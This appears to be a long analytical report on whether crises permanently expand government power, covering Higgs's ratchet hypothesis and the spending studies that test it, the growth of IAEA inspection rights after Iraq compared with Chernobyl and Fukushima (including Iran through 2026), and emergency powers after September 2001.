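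The postwar result has a different cause. Britain's spending share rose in bad years and fell in good ones by similar amounts, but it also grew strongly in the year after a good one. Durevall and Henrekson calculate that this asymmetry added close to 10 percentage points to the share between 1948 and 1984, about 70% of its total growth. Because this growth followed booms, it wasn't a case of the government exploiting crises.

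This was mainly a test of Richard Bird's theory about recessions. It works best for ordinary recessions and provides less evidence about Higgs's theory. Durevall and Henrekson leave out the First World War and use separate terms to absorb several years of the Second, because such extreme figures would dominate the estimates. They also calculate the trend with a flexible filter that follows the data, so part of a long depression counts as a lower trend.

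For the wars, they rely on charts that compare each year's spending share with its previous peak. Both countries seem to show displacement after the First World War, although in the figures Higgs reprints, Swedish spending was barely higher in 1920 than in 1913. After the Second World War, they can find displacement in Britain only by ignoring the underlying trend. In Sweden, rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s obscured any sign of displacement.

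They also tested the main rival theory, Wagner's law, which doesn't explain the whole record either. The German economist Adolph Wagner expected government's share of output to rise as people grew richer. His law fits both countries reasonably well from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, excluding the years around the First World War. Before 1860 the share fell as incomes rose. Since the 1970s the relationship appears only after adjusting for the number of children and old people, who are the main users of schools and pensions.

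*Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2001) provides better evidence for a recession ratchet. It examines central government spending in 22 OECD countries from 1975 to 1998. The ratio of spending to output rose by about 1.8% for each percentage point by which economic growth fell short of a country's average, but fell by only about 0.7% for each point above average, so the decreases in good years did not offset the increases in bad ones.

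Hercowitz and Strawczynski's model includes a force that pulls spending back as it rises, so the ratchet eventually levels off. The ratchet adds about 2% of GDP to spending in the long run, while average spending rose from 27.4% to 35.9% of GDP over roughly the same period. Recessions would then account for about a quarter of the increase. When they estimated the effect separately for each country, it was positive in 16 of the 22 but statistically significant in only three, which they attributed to the small number of years in the data. They found no sign that weak governments were more prone to the ratchet. Unemployment benefits and public works can produce the pattern without any new authority.

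### Neutral Sweden

The economist Tyler Cowen used Sweden as a counterexample to the ratchet. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it acquired one of the largest governments in the developed world. Cowen also pointed out that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that many grew a good deal in the 1970s after a prosperous and relatively calm decade. *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (Cowen 2021) offers a partial explanation that doesn't depend on crises. Governments as large as today's require communications and organization that became possible only in the late nineteenth century.

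The economist Bryan Caplan had believed Higgs's account for more than a decade until this argument changed his mind. In a 2014 post on the economics website Econlib, he wrote that he had realized he had never checked the Swedish data. Staying out of the Second World War cost Sweden almost as much as taking part. Government's share of output jumped by about 25 percentage points there during the war, compared with 35 in the United States.

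Cowen replied in the comments that the chart further weakened Higgs's case, because the wartime spike hadn't moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan accused him of changing his argument, which had originally been that Sweden had no wartime crisis, when it plainly had one. Caplan also thought the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that spending fell only part of the way back after the war. Another reader asked how anyone could know where to start the steeper line. Higgs also commented, complaining that the discussion had little to do with his claims.

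Caplan's chart came from the economist Gordon Tullock, who had drawn yet another conclusion from it. In his encyclopedia article *Government Spending*, Tullock argues that a ratchet can explain neither the long period of stable American spending before 1929 nor the steady growth after 1953. If crises were responsible, spending should have risen in steps and then leveled off.

Caplan was right that Sweden is a poor control case for the United States, because a neutral country surrounded by a world war is also in crisis. But Cowen was right about the timing, since most of the rise in Sweden's spending share came in the two decades after 1960. Later events fit the ratchet even less well. Durevall and Henrekson note that the share peaked in 1982 and again in 1993, both times in an economic crisis, and fell after each peak. By 2006 it was 54.3%, down from about 60% in 1980.

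A large state can therefore develop without a crisis ratchet, and a crisis can leave a state smaller. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), Higgs limits his claim to American emergencies since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, when he thinks the necessary ideology took hold. He also rejects the idea that a hypothesis fails unless it fits every country in every period. Sweden and Tullock's nineteenth-century evidence fall outside those limits, so they don't contradict his claim. But the limits also leave only one country and perhaps half a dozen large crises to study, too few for statistics to tell us much.

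### Seventy countries and two versions

Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, compared 70 countries, some in crisis and some not, from 1966 to 2010, using crisis dates from the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They generally found no statistically significant effect on the size of government, or on how much it did, five and ten years after a crisis. The main exception over those periods was that regulation tended to decrease in the ten years after inflation and currency crises, which is the opposite of a ratchet.

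They also compared countries from 1970 to 2010. Those that spent more years in crisis ended up with weaker legal systems and less secure property rights. Of all their results, this comes closest to the change Higgs has in mind, because a state that can easily override owners has a power that doesn't show up in its budget. But countries with weak courts may also be more likely to have financial crises.

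Results differ between versions of this work. *Crises and Government*, the working paper by Bologna and Young (2014), found that banking crises were associated with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. Neither pattern is among the main findings of the published article. A later book chapter with the same title (2018) reports that government grew after currency crises, and more over ten years than over five. Given these differences, the safest reading is that any average effect is too small or too variable for these data to establish.

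The ratchet may vary because governments respond to crises according to their politics. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, looked at economic growth crises in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. Government size and regulation rose more when the left was in office, a difference that an average over all governments would largely hide. They also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies became permanent, whichever party governed next.

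The working paper again made a stronger claim than the published version. In *And Yet It Grows*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2016) studied 68 countries up to 2010 and reported clear evidence of ratchets in every policy area. They also found the expansion under both centrist and left-wing governments. The published version adds five years of data, which include much of the budget cutting that followed the 2008 financial crisis. That may be why its claim is weaker, though revisions to the method could also explain it.

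*And Yet It Grows* proposes that left-wing governments expand the state during a crisis, and that right-wing governments tend not to shrink it when they return to power. If this is right, the ratchet depends on elected politicians choosing not to reverse policies they could reverse, and doesn't require officials who cling to their powers. A right-wing government may leave a program alone because voters like it, or because removing it would take more political effort than it seems worth.

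Both studies measure regulation as well as spending, so the complaint that economists look only at budgets only partly applies to them. However, the crises they cover are mostly financial or economic. The world wars are central to Higgs's account, and neither study covers a period that includes one.

### Did pandemic spending recede?

In 2020 nearly every rich country suffered the same shock at about the same time, and most had already published plans for the years ahead. Government spending in OECD countries averaged 40.9% of GDP in 2019, according to the OECD. *General government expenditures*, also from the OECD, puts the average at 48.3% in 2020 and 42.6% in 2023. About three quarters of the increase had therefore gone within three years. The remaining increase was 1.7% of GDP, and spending was still above its 2019 level in 31 of the 38 member countries. Between 2023 and 2024, spending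 as a share of GDP fell in only 9 of the 28 countries with data.

The OECD's *The rise and fall of public social spending with the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that average social spending rose from 20% of GDP in 2019 to 23% in 2020. More than 80% of that increase came from higher spending, and little from falling output. The part of the increase that remained in 2023 is harder to interpret, because a comparison with 2019 doesn't show what spending would have been without the pandemic. Aging populations would have raised pension and health costs anyway, and European governments were subsidizing energy bills by then.

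Measuring government spending as a share of GDP can also mislead. Norway's share fell by 4.3 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, the largest fall in the OECD, yet Norway also had the largest rise in spending per person. The share probably fell because high gas prices made GDP grow faster than spending.

Australia shows the risk of declaring a ratchet too early. The Australia Institute's *Permanent and political* (2022) observed that federal spending was well above its pre-pandemic path, even though ministers had called the support temporary and unemployment was already lower than before the pandemic. The Treasury expected spending to stay well above that path. But by 2023, spending by all levels of Australian government was 3 percentage points lower as a share of GDP than in 2019. The Treasury's forecast may still have been right, because it compared federal spending with its pre-pandemic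 path, not total government spending with GDP. Whether Australia had a ratchet depends on which measure is used.

The most detailed evidence comes from Finland's National Audit Office. In *Valtion budjetin menolisäykset COVID-19-pandemian aikana*, a report on additions to the state budget during the pandemic, Kangasrääsiö and Keskinen (2025) compared spending with what the government had planned beforehand. Spending from 2020 to 2023 exceeded the plans by €41 billion, or about €10 billion a year. Nearly 70% of the additions made in 2020 went to fighting the virus and supporting households and companies. That share fell to 39% in 2021 and almost to zero by 2024, while unrelated additions accelerated, mostly for local government, the running costs of the state administration, and defense.

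The crisis programs in Finland thus ended, and other spending replaced them. This resembles what Peacock and Wiseman saw in Britain between the wars, when civil spending grew as war costs fell. But the Finnish government made room to spend in a different way, and it hardly changed taxes. In April 2020 it suspended its own spending limits for the first time since the present system began in 2003. EU governments had suspended their common budget rules a few weeks earlier, and the European Central Bank was keeping borrowing cheap. Kangasrääsiö and Keskinen attribute most of the lasting increase to additions made after the rules were suspended.

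Rigid budgeting also contributed. Ministries received more money in 2020 and 2021 than they could use, and the high allocations carried over into the next two years. Some of the growth was therefore in authorized spending, and ministries spent less than they were allocated.

A pre-crisis plan is a better guide to what a government would have spent without the crisis than an extrapolation of past spending, but governments often exceed their plans in normal times. Because the war in Ukraine would have raised Finnish defense spending even without the pandemic, Kangasrääsiö and Keskinen separate the responses to the two events. They recommend limiting any future suspension of the rules to costs that the crisis makes necessary. If they are right about the cause, the authority to ignore spending limits is the one to watch in a crisis, because governments can use it to pay for things unrelated to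 the emergency.

Evidence on pandemic regulation is more limited. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, an article on American states, introduced new counts of regulatory restrictions. The number of restrictions grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021, with most of the increase in states run by Democrats. These changes are small, and because the counts end before the pandemic did, they show that states added rules during the crisis but not whether the rules stayed.

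### What could count against Higgs

Higgs thinks most of this research measures the wrong thing. In the History News Network article, he complains that economists take his hypothesis to be about spending and reject it when they find no lasting rise in the spending trend. His hypothesis always covered the government's scope and power as well, and there is no convenient data series for changes in these.

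His example is the circle around Henry Stimson, who ran the War Department from 1940 to 1945. Many of the people who directed postwar American foreign policy had worked with or under him. Higgs quotes the historian Godfrey Hodgson, who wrote that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". They took their contacts and beliefs back to their law firms and universities. Higgs says no econometrician could extract such a legacy from a statistical series.

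Higgs is right that a flat spending trend doesn't refute a claim about legal authority. By the same reasoning, a rising trend is poor support for it, yet in 1985 he cited conventional measures of government's size as showing the ratchet pattern. The claim that crises leave a legacy of attitudes is also very hard to disprove, because almost any later policy could reflect something policymakers learned in a war.

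Hall and Yonk cite a cruder measure of scope, the length of the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules and notices. The Register grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. But it also includes proposals, announcements and repeals, so even abolishing a rule adds pages.

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, says that after a crisis some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws remain in force, and some court decisions stand as precedents. These would be more useful to count. A researcher could list every power a government acquired in a given crisis and record whether it expired, whether the legislature repealed it, and whether anyone used it again. The list would have to come from the time of the crisis, because someone who starts from powers still in use today, such as rent regulation, and traces them back to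 a war will always find a ratchet.

Even a long list of crisis powers still in force would prove little without a comparison, because legislatures seldom repeal ordinary laws either. Suppose that 60% of the powers granted in a crisis were still in force 20 years later, along with 60% of similar powers granted in quiet years. Crises might still matter by producing more new powers at once, but those powers wouldn't be any harder to remove. Higgs's argument would be weaker still if countries that escaped the crisis had adopted much the same powers within the same 20 years, since the crisis would then have affected only when the powers were adopted.

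His explanation could also be wrong even where the ratchet holds. He thinks people come to accept emergency controls by living under them. If surveys showed that support for controls rose in a crisis and then returned to its old level while the controls stayed, something else must have kept them in place, perhaps the groups that profited from them. The claim about Stimson's circle could be tested too. A historian could compare lawyers who served in wartime Washington with lawyers of similar age and background who stayed in private practice, and see whether the first group later favored a more powerful government. The comparison would need evidence of their views before 1940, because lawyers who already favored a powerful government may have been more likely to volunteer.

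## Nuclear inspectors after Iraq, Chernobyl and Fukushima

An international inspectorate's powers are easier to list than a national government's, because its member states have to write down what the inspectors may see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and the usual model in proposals for an international AI agency, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. A Director General runs its staff, the Secretariat, and answers to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The members gave inspectors new rights after the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq, but they gave the agency very little binding power after the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

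### What inspectors could see before 1991

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967.

In practice, safeguards were a form of bookkeeping. Each state reported how much uranium and plutonium it had and where it kept them. Inspectors measured the material, sealed containers, installed cameras and compared their findings with the state's accounts. A model agreement of 1972 limited their routine visits to agreed points inside facilities that the state had declared, so they had no routine access to undeclared buildings.

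After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program. The Washington Institute notes that Iraq had until then outwardly complied in full with its obligations. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those the agency was inspecting. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the inspectors could have done better, but the main fault lay in the system. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country but gave the agency little information about anything outside the declared facilities, so the agency's mandate was much broader than its means of carrying it out.

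### The special mandate in Iraq

In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare any material usable in nuclear weapons and hand it over to the IAEA, which could also destroy or remove the equipment used to make it. Iraq at first concealed much of its nuclear program, so in August the Council demanded unconditional access to any site or record and allowed inspectors to fly over the country. In October it approved a plan for long-term monitoring. One of the inspectors calls these powers "dream conditions for verification" in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory.

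The agency carried out this mandate, but the governments that had just defeated Iraq designed it and later withdrew it. The inspectors left Iraq in 1998, returned in 2002 and left again just before the American-led invasion of 2003. The Council formally ended the mandate in 2007. The most intrusive powers the IAEA has held thus applied to one defeated country, and the agency gained no equivalent power over any other.

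South Africa gave inspectors wide access without being compelled to. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, recounts that the government had secretly dismantled its bombs by 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. The agency learned from these inspections how to check whether a country's declaration was complete, but they depended on a government that wanted to be believed.

### Special inspections and the North Korean refusal

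After Iraq, the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, wanted inspectors to be able to look for undeclared material in other countries too. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections, including at undeclared sites, when a state's information was inadequate. It said it expected them to be rare. The model agreement of 1972 already included this power, but the agency had never used it at an undeclared site.

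The Board also changed the rule on design information. Previously, states had to supply the plans of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, by which time they could have built most of it. The Board now asked for the plans as soon as a government decided to build. The Secretariat could make this change under existing agreements, without a new treaty.

North Korea soon tested the right to special inspections. Its first declaration of plutonium didn't match the inspectors' measurements, and in February 1993 Blix demanded access to two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but did not force it to. The agency has apparently not demanded a special inspection since, even when Syria blocked access to places linked to a suspected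 reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Member states can reaffirm an agency's power without making it usable. The agency may have concluded that another refusal would damage its authority more than not asking.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the Secretariat began a broader reform called Programme 93+2. The name refers to its deadline two years later, when the NPT's members were due to decide whether to extend the treaty. According to another PNNL account, the agency sorted its proposals by whether they needed new legal authority.

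In 1995 the IAEA Secretariat began to introduce the measures that required no new legal authority. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces in places they were already allowed to enter and have a laboratory test the samples for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. They had used this technique in Iraq under a special mandate, and it now spread to other countries without that mandate.

The remaining measures required states to accept new obligations. A committee of member states negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997. Governments with large civilian nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, worried about costs and commercial secrets. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The table compares it with the standard agreement.

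| | Standard agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the design of facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of key equipment |
| Access at nuclear sites | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on the site |
| Access elsewhere | Mainly through a special inspection | Other declared locations, and environmental samples at any location the agency names |
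| Notice | 24 hours or a week for most routine visits | 24 hours, or two hours for other buildings on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

The protocol still limits inspectors' access. A state may protect secret or commercially sensitive information during a visit. If it can't provide access to a location away from its nuclear sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way. The agency can take samples across wide areas only if the Board approves the method.

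The IAEA's staff therefore drafted much of the expansion, and governments then negotiated limits on it. Each state also decides whether to sign an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, of which 144 had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought both kinds of agreement into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which would bring the totals to 193 and 146.

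Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, reports that Brazil has not joined the protocol and opposes making it the standard for safeguards. A draft final document from an NPT review conference called joining a "sovereign decision", though a state that joins is legally bound. Inspectors have kept their new authority for almost three decades, but it still does not cover every state.

The protocol has not steadily increased inspections, either. Once the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared material, it can cut back some routine checks. The IAEA's 2025 report describes a revised method for planning inspections in such states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

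Even without Iraq, the trouble in North Korea might have prompted a similar reform a few years later, and the 1995 conference gave governments a reason to show that the treaty worked. But Iraq had shown that a state could pass inspections while building a bomb program, which was hard for any member to dismiss.

Later attempts to reform safeguards had mixed results. Mayhew (2023) distinguishes reforms that reacted to events from "proactive" ones, and finds that much of the system's evolution has been reactive. In one proactive change, the Secretariat got the Board in 2005 to tighten an arrangement that excused states with little nuclear material from most checks. By mid-2025, 86 states were using the stricter version and 13 the old one. The agency now declines to draw any safeguards conclusion for those 13, which puts some pressure on them to change.

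Mayhew also counts as proactive a committee that the United States promoted in the mid-2000s to strengthen safeguards further. But it could equally be seen as a response to a shock, because President George W. Bush proposed it in February 2004, a week after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. The committee's members disagreed about whether the agency needed more powers, and it closed in 2007 having achieved little, so alarm over the Khan affair did not by itself give the agency new powers.

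### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government didn't announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Western leaders and Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international warning system, and within five months IAEA members adopted two conventions.

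The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could send significant radiation across its borders. The state must also say when and where the accident happened and supply data that would help others protect themselves. Under the Convention on Assistance, a state can ask for help, and the IAEA passes on requests and coordinates the response. Other states decide whether they can help and on what terms. Neither convention lets the agency inspect a reactor or order an operator to change anything.

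Governments moved quickly partly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The crisis led them to make this advice binding, much as the Security Council did with terrorist financing in 2001. But the obligations fell on states, and the agency mainly gained work relaying information and coordinating between them. In 1994 governments added a Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they report to one another on their own plants and answer questions at regular meetings. It contains no penalties and gives the IAEA no right to inspect.

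After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Yukiya Amano, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed that international experts review the safety of one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. That September, member states instead endorsed an action plan that "strongly encouraged" governments to invite such reviews. Some members, including Germany, complained that the plan was too weak. It did give the agency one new task, which was to publish its own analysis of how a future emergency might develop. During the Fukushima accident, the agency had mostly relayed what Japan told it.

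Switzerland tried again by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have made states upgrade existing plants to limit radioactive releases in an accident. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

### Why states accept more intrusion over weapons

The amount of harm can't explain the difference. Chernobyl contaminated farmland in several countries, while Iraq had not finished a single bomb.

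One common explanation is that inspectors are more useful where a government has a motive to cheat. If a country is secretly building a bomb, its neighbors can't rely on its word. A country with a dangerous reactor would suffer most from an accident, so it has its own reasons to prevent one. This is partly right, but governments and companies hide safety problems too. The Soviet Union delayed announcing the Chernobyl accident, and in 2002 the company that ran Fukushima admitted that it had falsified inspection records.

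Existing law also mattered. Most states had already agreed under the NPT to safeguards on all their nuclear material, so after Iraq the agency could argue that it needed better tools for a job it already had. No comparable treaty covered reactor safety, which governments regarded as the responsibility of national regulators. An international body with power over safety would also have shared the blame when a plant it had approved failed.

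The most persuasive explanation may be that the two kinds of inspection would have burdened different countries. The five recognized nuclear powers supported stronger safeguards that applied mainly to other countries. Their own Additional Protocols are voluntary and more limited. Binding safety inspections, by contrast, would have applied to the United States, France, Russia and China, which have many of the world's reactors. American opposition to the Swiss amendment fits this explanation, although the United States also argued that amending the convention would take too long.

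The European Union is an exception. In 2014 its governments made joint reviews of nuclear safety compulsory at least every six years for all members, including France. States can therefore accept binding outside review of their reactors. It probably helped that EU countries are close neighbors and already had common institutions that could make law.

### What Iran has withdrawn

The agency's members have not formally revoked the Additional Protocol, but a single state can withdraw much of the access it has given inspectors. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and did so again from January 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear program. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. According to an ABC 17 News timeline, Iran told the agency it would stop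 the additional monitoring on February 23, 2021. Because Iran had not ratified the protocol, the agency could not legally hold Iran to it.

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, binds Iran for as long as it belongs to the NPT. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Iran has stayed in the treaty but refused much of the access the agreement requires.

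On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran agreed on inspection procedures in September and declared that agreement terminated in November. By late February 2026, according to the same report, inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities. They had visited all 13 facilities that had not been bombed except one, a plant in the early stages of construction.

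A new war began on February 28, and the IAEA carried out no inspections in Iran for about three months. It returned to the Bushehr power station in early June. By then, it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year, according to the IAEA (2026). Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that month on ending the war. The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said the deal granted inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

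In Iran, a crisis reduced the IAEA's access while its formal mandate grew. In September 2025, Security Council resolutions requiring Iran to stop enriching uranium came back into effect after ten years of suspension, and the agency's Board asked it to verify that Iran had complied. Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration of these resolutions. The agency cannot enter the places where it would have to do the verification.

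Stronger enforcement depends on the states that oversee the agency, and they disagree. The Board voted 23 to 3 on September 9, 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any resolution. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions.

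In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place in Iran the agency inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat of attack while the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

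## Emergency powers after September 2001: do they persist, and can law prevent it?

A state can turn away an international inspector, as Iran has done, but people usually can't refuse their own government's emergency powers, so they depend on legislatures and courts to take those powers back. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American legal scholars argued about whether legislatures and courts could be relied on to do this. Congress has since renewed, rewritten or dropped many of the powers it granted then, so the scholars' arguments can now be checked against what happened.

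### How lawyers describe the ratchet

In *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), the legal scholars Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin doubt that emergency rule stays separate from ordinary law, even though governments present emergencies as brief interruptions of it. They worry that officials get used to wider discretion and come to see it as the least they need. Judges defer to the executive while the danger lasts, and their rulings remain as precedents. The next government starts from there, so a measure that would once have looked extreme looks like a small step. Higgs made a similar claim about citizens learning to live with controls, but Gross and Ní Aoláin focus mainly on officials and judges.

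In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the principle behind this precedent "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

Two laws from the United Kingdom show how temporary powers can last. In 1922 the new parliament of Northern Ireland passed a one-year Special Powers Act that allowed internment without trial. Legislators renewed it annually until 1928, then for five years, and made it permanent in 1933. It remained in force until 1973, long after the fighting that prompted it had ended. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Versions of it stayed in force until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The second case is weaker evidence,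 because the bombings continued for most of that period.

### What would make a power stick?

The most direct attack on this view came in Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which defends judges' habit of deferring to the executive in an emergency. It replies to critics who say that judges overlook two special dangers, a ratchet in executive power and bad policy made in a panic.

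They ask what mechanism would prevent emergency powers from being reduced after the crisis. If frightened voters and legislators can expand the president's powers, it isn't obvious why they can't reduce those powers once they are calm. The theory also requires people to be strangely short-sighted. Legislators who expected every grant of power to be permanent would presumably grant less, or insist on an expiry date.

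Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergencies caused the growth in presidential power that worries the critics, since long-term changes in technology and population could explain it. They think power can move in either direction, and they also reject the idea of a ratchet towards liberty, in which the country regrets each emergency's excesses and restrains the government more tightly in the next one. Someone looking only at individual rights could invent such a ratchet, because those rights have grown too. The government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War but did nothing on that scale to American Muslims after 2001.

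Finally, they argue that a ratchet is bad only if the new level of power is worse than the old one. If airport security was too lax before September 2001, keeping the stricter checks corrects a mistake.

The president's veto is a plausible ratchet mechanism in American law. Congress can grant the president a power by simple majorities (218 votes in a full House of Representatives and 51 in the Senate), but if the president wants to keep it, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber (290 and 67) to take it back. The veto protects ordinary laws in the same way, but a president who vetoes the repeal of an emergency power is usually protecting their own power. Congress can prevent this with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. So Posner and Vermeule are right that a ratchet isn't inevitable, but whether one appears depends a good deal on how Congress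 writes the law.

### Tushnet's response

The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet answered Posner and Vermeule in 2004 by separating two effects of an emergency. First, an emergency provides information. The September attacks showed that airlines had been wrong to assume that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly a plane. Second, it loosens political constraints. Some officials had known about the terrorist threat for years and cared less about civil liberties than most Americans did. They learned little from the attacks, but they could now enact what they had already wanted. Posner and Vermeule accept both effects in their reply, *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004). Tushnet suspected that politicians in this position would exploit errors in how people reason, such as anchoring, the tendency to judge things against the first figure or example one meets.

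Posner and Vermeule answer that politicians use tricks in normal times too, and that looser constraints often do good. They credit the Civil War with emancipation, the First World War with the income tax and votes for women, and the Depression with Social Security and labor regulation. Soldiers have a strong claim to vote for the government that sends them to fight. Emergencies can also break up an unjust status quo that ordinary politics protects, so judges have reason not to intervene.

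This supports their argument that persistence can be good but weakens their argument that nothing makes powers persist. The income tax, Social Security and labor regulation also appear in Higgs's account, and they are worth listing only because they lasted. If ordinary politics entrenches whatever is already in place, it will also entrench whatever an emergency leaves behind, which looks very much like the mechanism they say is missing.

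The remaining disagreement is about whether the new level is better, and a list of reforms that most people now admire can't settle it. Emancipation, for example, freed people from other people's power, so it is little help in deciding whether a government should keep the power to collect phone records.

### What Congress granted in 2001

In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) tests the claim that frightened legislators give the executive too much power. He looks at two American laws from 2001 and a British one that followed the London bombings of July 2005. In each case the executive got substantially less than it had asked for.

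The White House wanted authority to use force against those responsible for the September attacks and to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Congress authorized force only against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had harbored them. It also refused to let the president spend whatever he thought necessary to fight terrorism. Minutes before the vote, senators rejected a request to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly covered military force at home.

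The Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, expanded the government's powers to search and to monitor communications. The administration's draft would have let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds, without review by a court. Congress limited this detention to seven days and added judicial review. House Republicans insisted on sunset clauses for many of the most controversial sections, though the president's negotiators objected vehemently.

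In Britain, Tony Blair's government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge instead of 14. Parliament refused and settled on 28, and ministers had to ask it to renew that limit every year. In January 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14 days, which was still twice the seven days allowed in 2001.

Vermeule shows that legislators bargain even in the first days after an attack. But the executive may later use a narrow statute broadly. The 2001 authorization had no expiry date, and later presidents relied on it to fight groups that had played no part in the attacks, including Islamic State from 2014. After losing the argument over detention, the administration held more than 700 foreigners under existing immigration law, some for months. The powers the executive requests and receives in a statute are therefore an incomplete measure of the power it ends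 up with.

### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and extended the other two until 2009. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let the government obtain business records with an order from a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress kept extending both until 2015.

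The secret court had meanwhile accepted that the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States could be relevant to terrorism investigations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting them in bulk. Almost nobody outside the government knew this until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program.

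The expiry date that June forced Congress to act. The provisions lapsed for a day, and then the USA Freedom Act revived them until December 2019. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get the court's approval to search them for a particular number or account. The new system worked badly, and by 2019 the NSA had shut it down. The administration still asked Congress to renew the power permanently, as the theory that agencies cling to authority would predict.

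Congress extended the provisions once more, to March 15, 2020, and then failed to agree on a renewal. The Senate passed an amended bill in May, but President Trump threatened to veto it and House leaders dropped it. The business records law reverted to roughly its pre-September 2001 text, which covered only a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car rental firms. Investigators could still use the broader power in cases they had opened before the deadline. Congress had still not restored that power when it next renewed a major surveillance law, in 2024.

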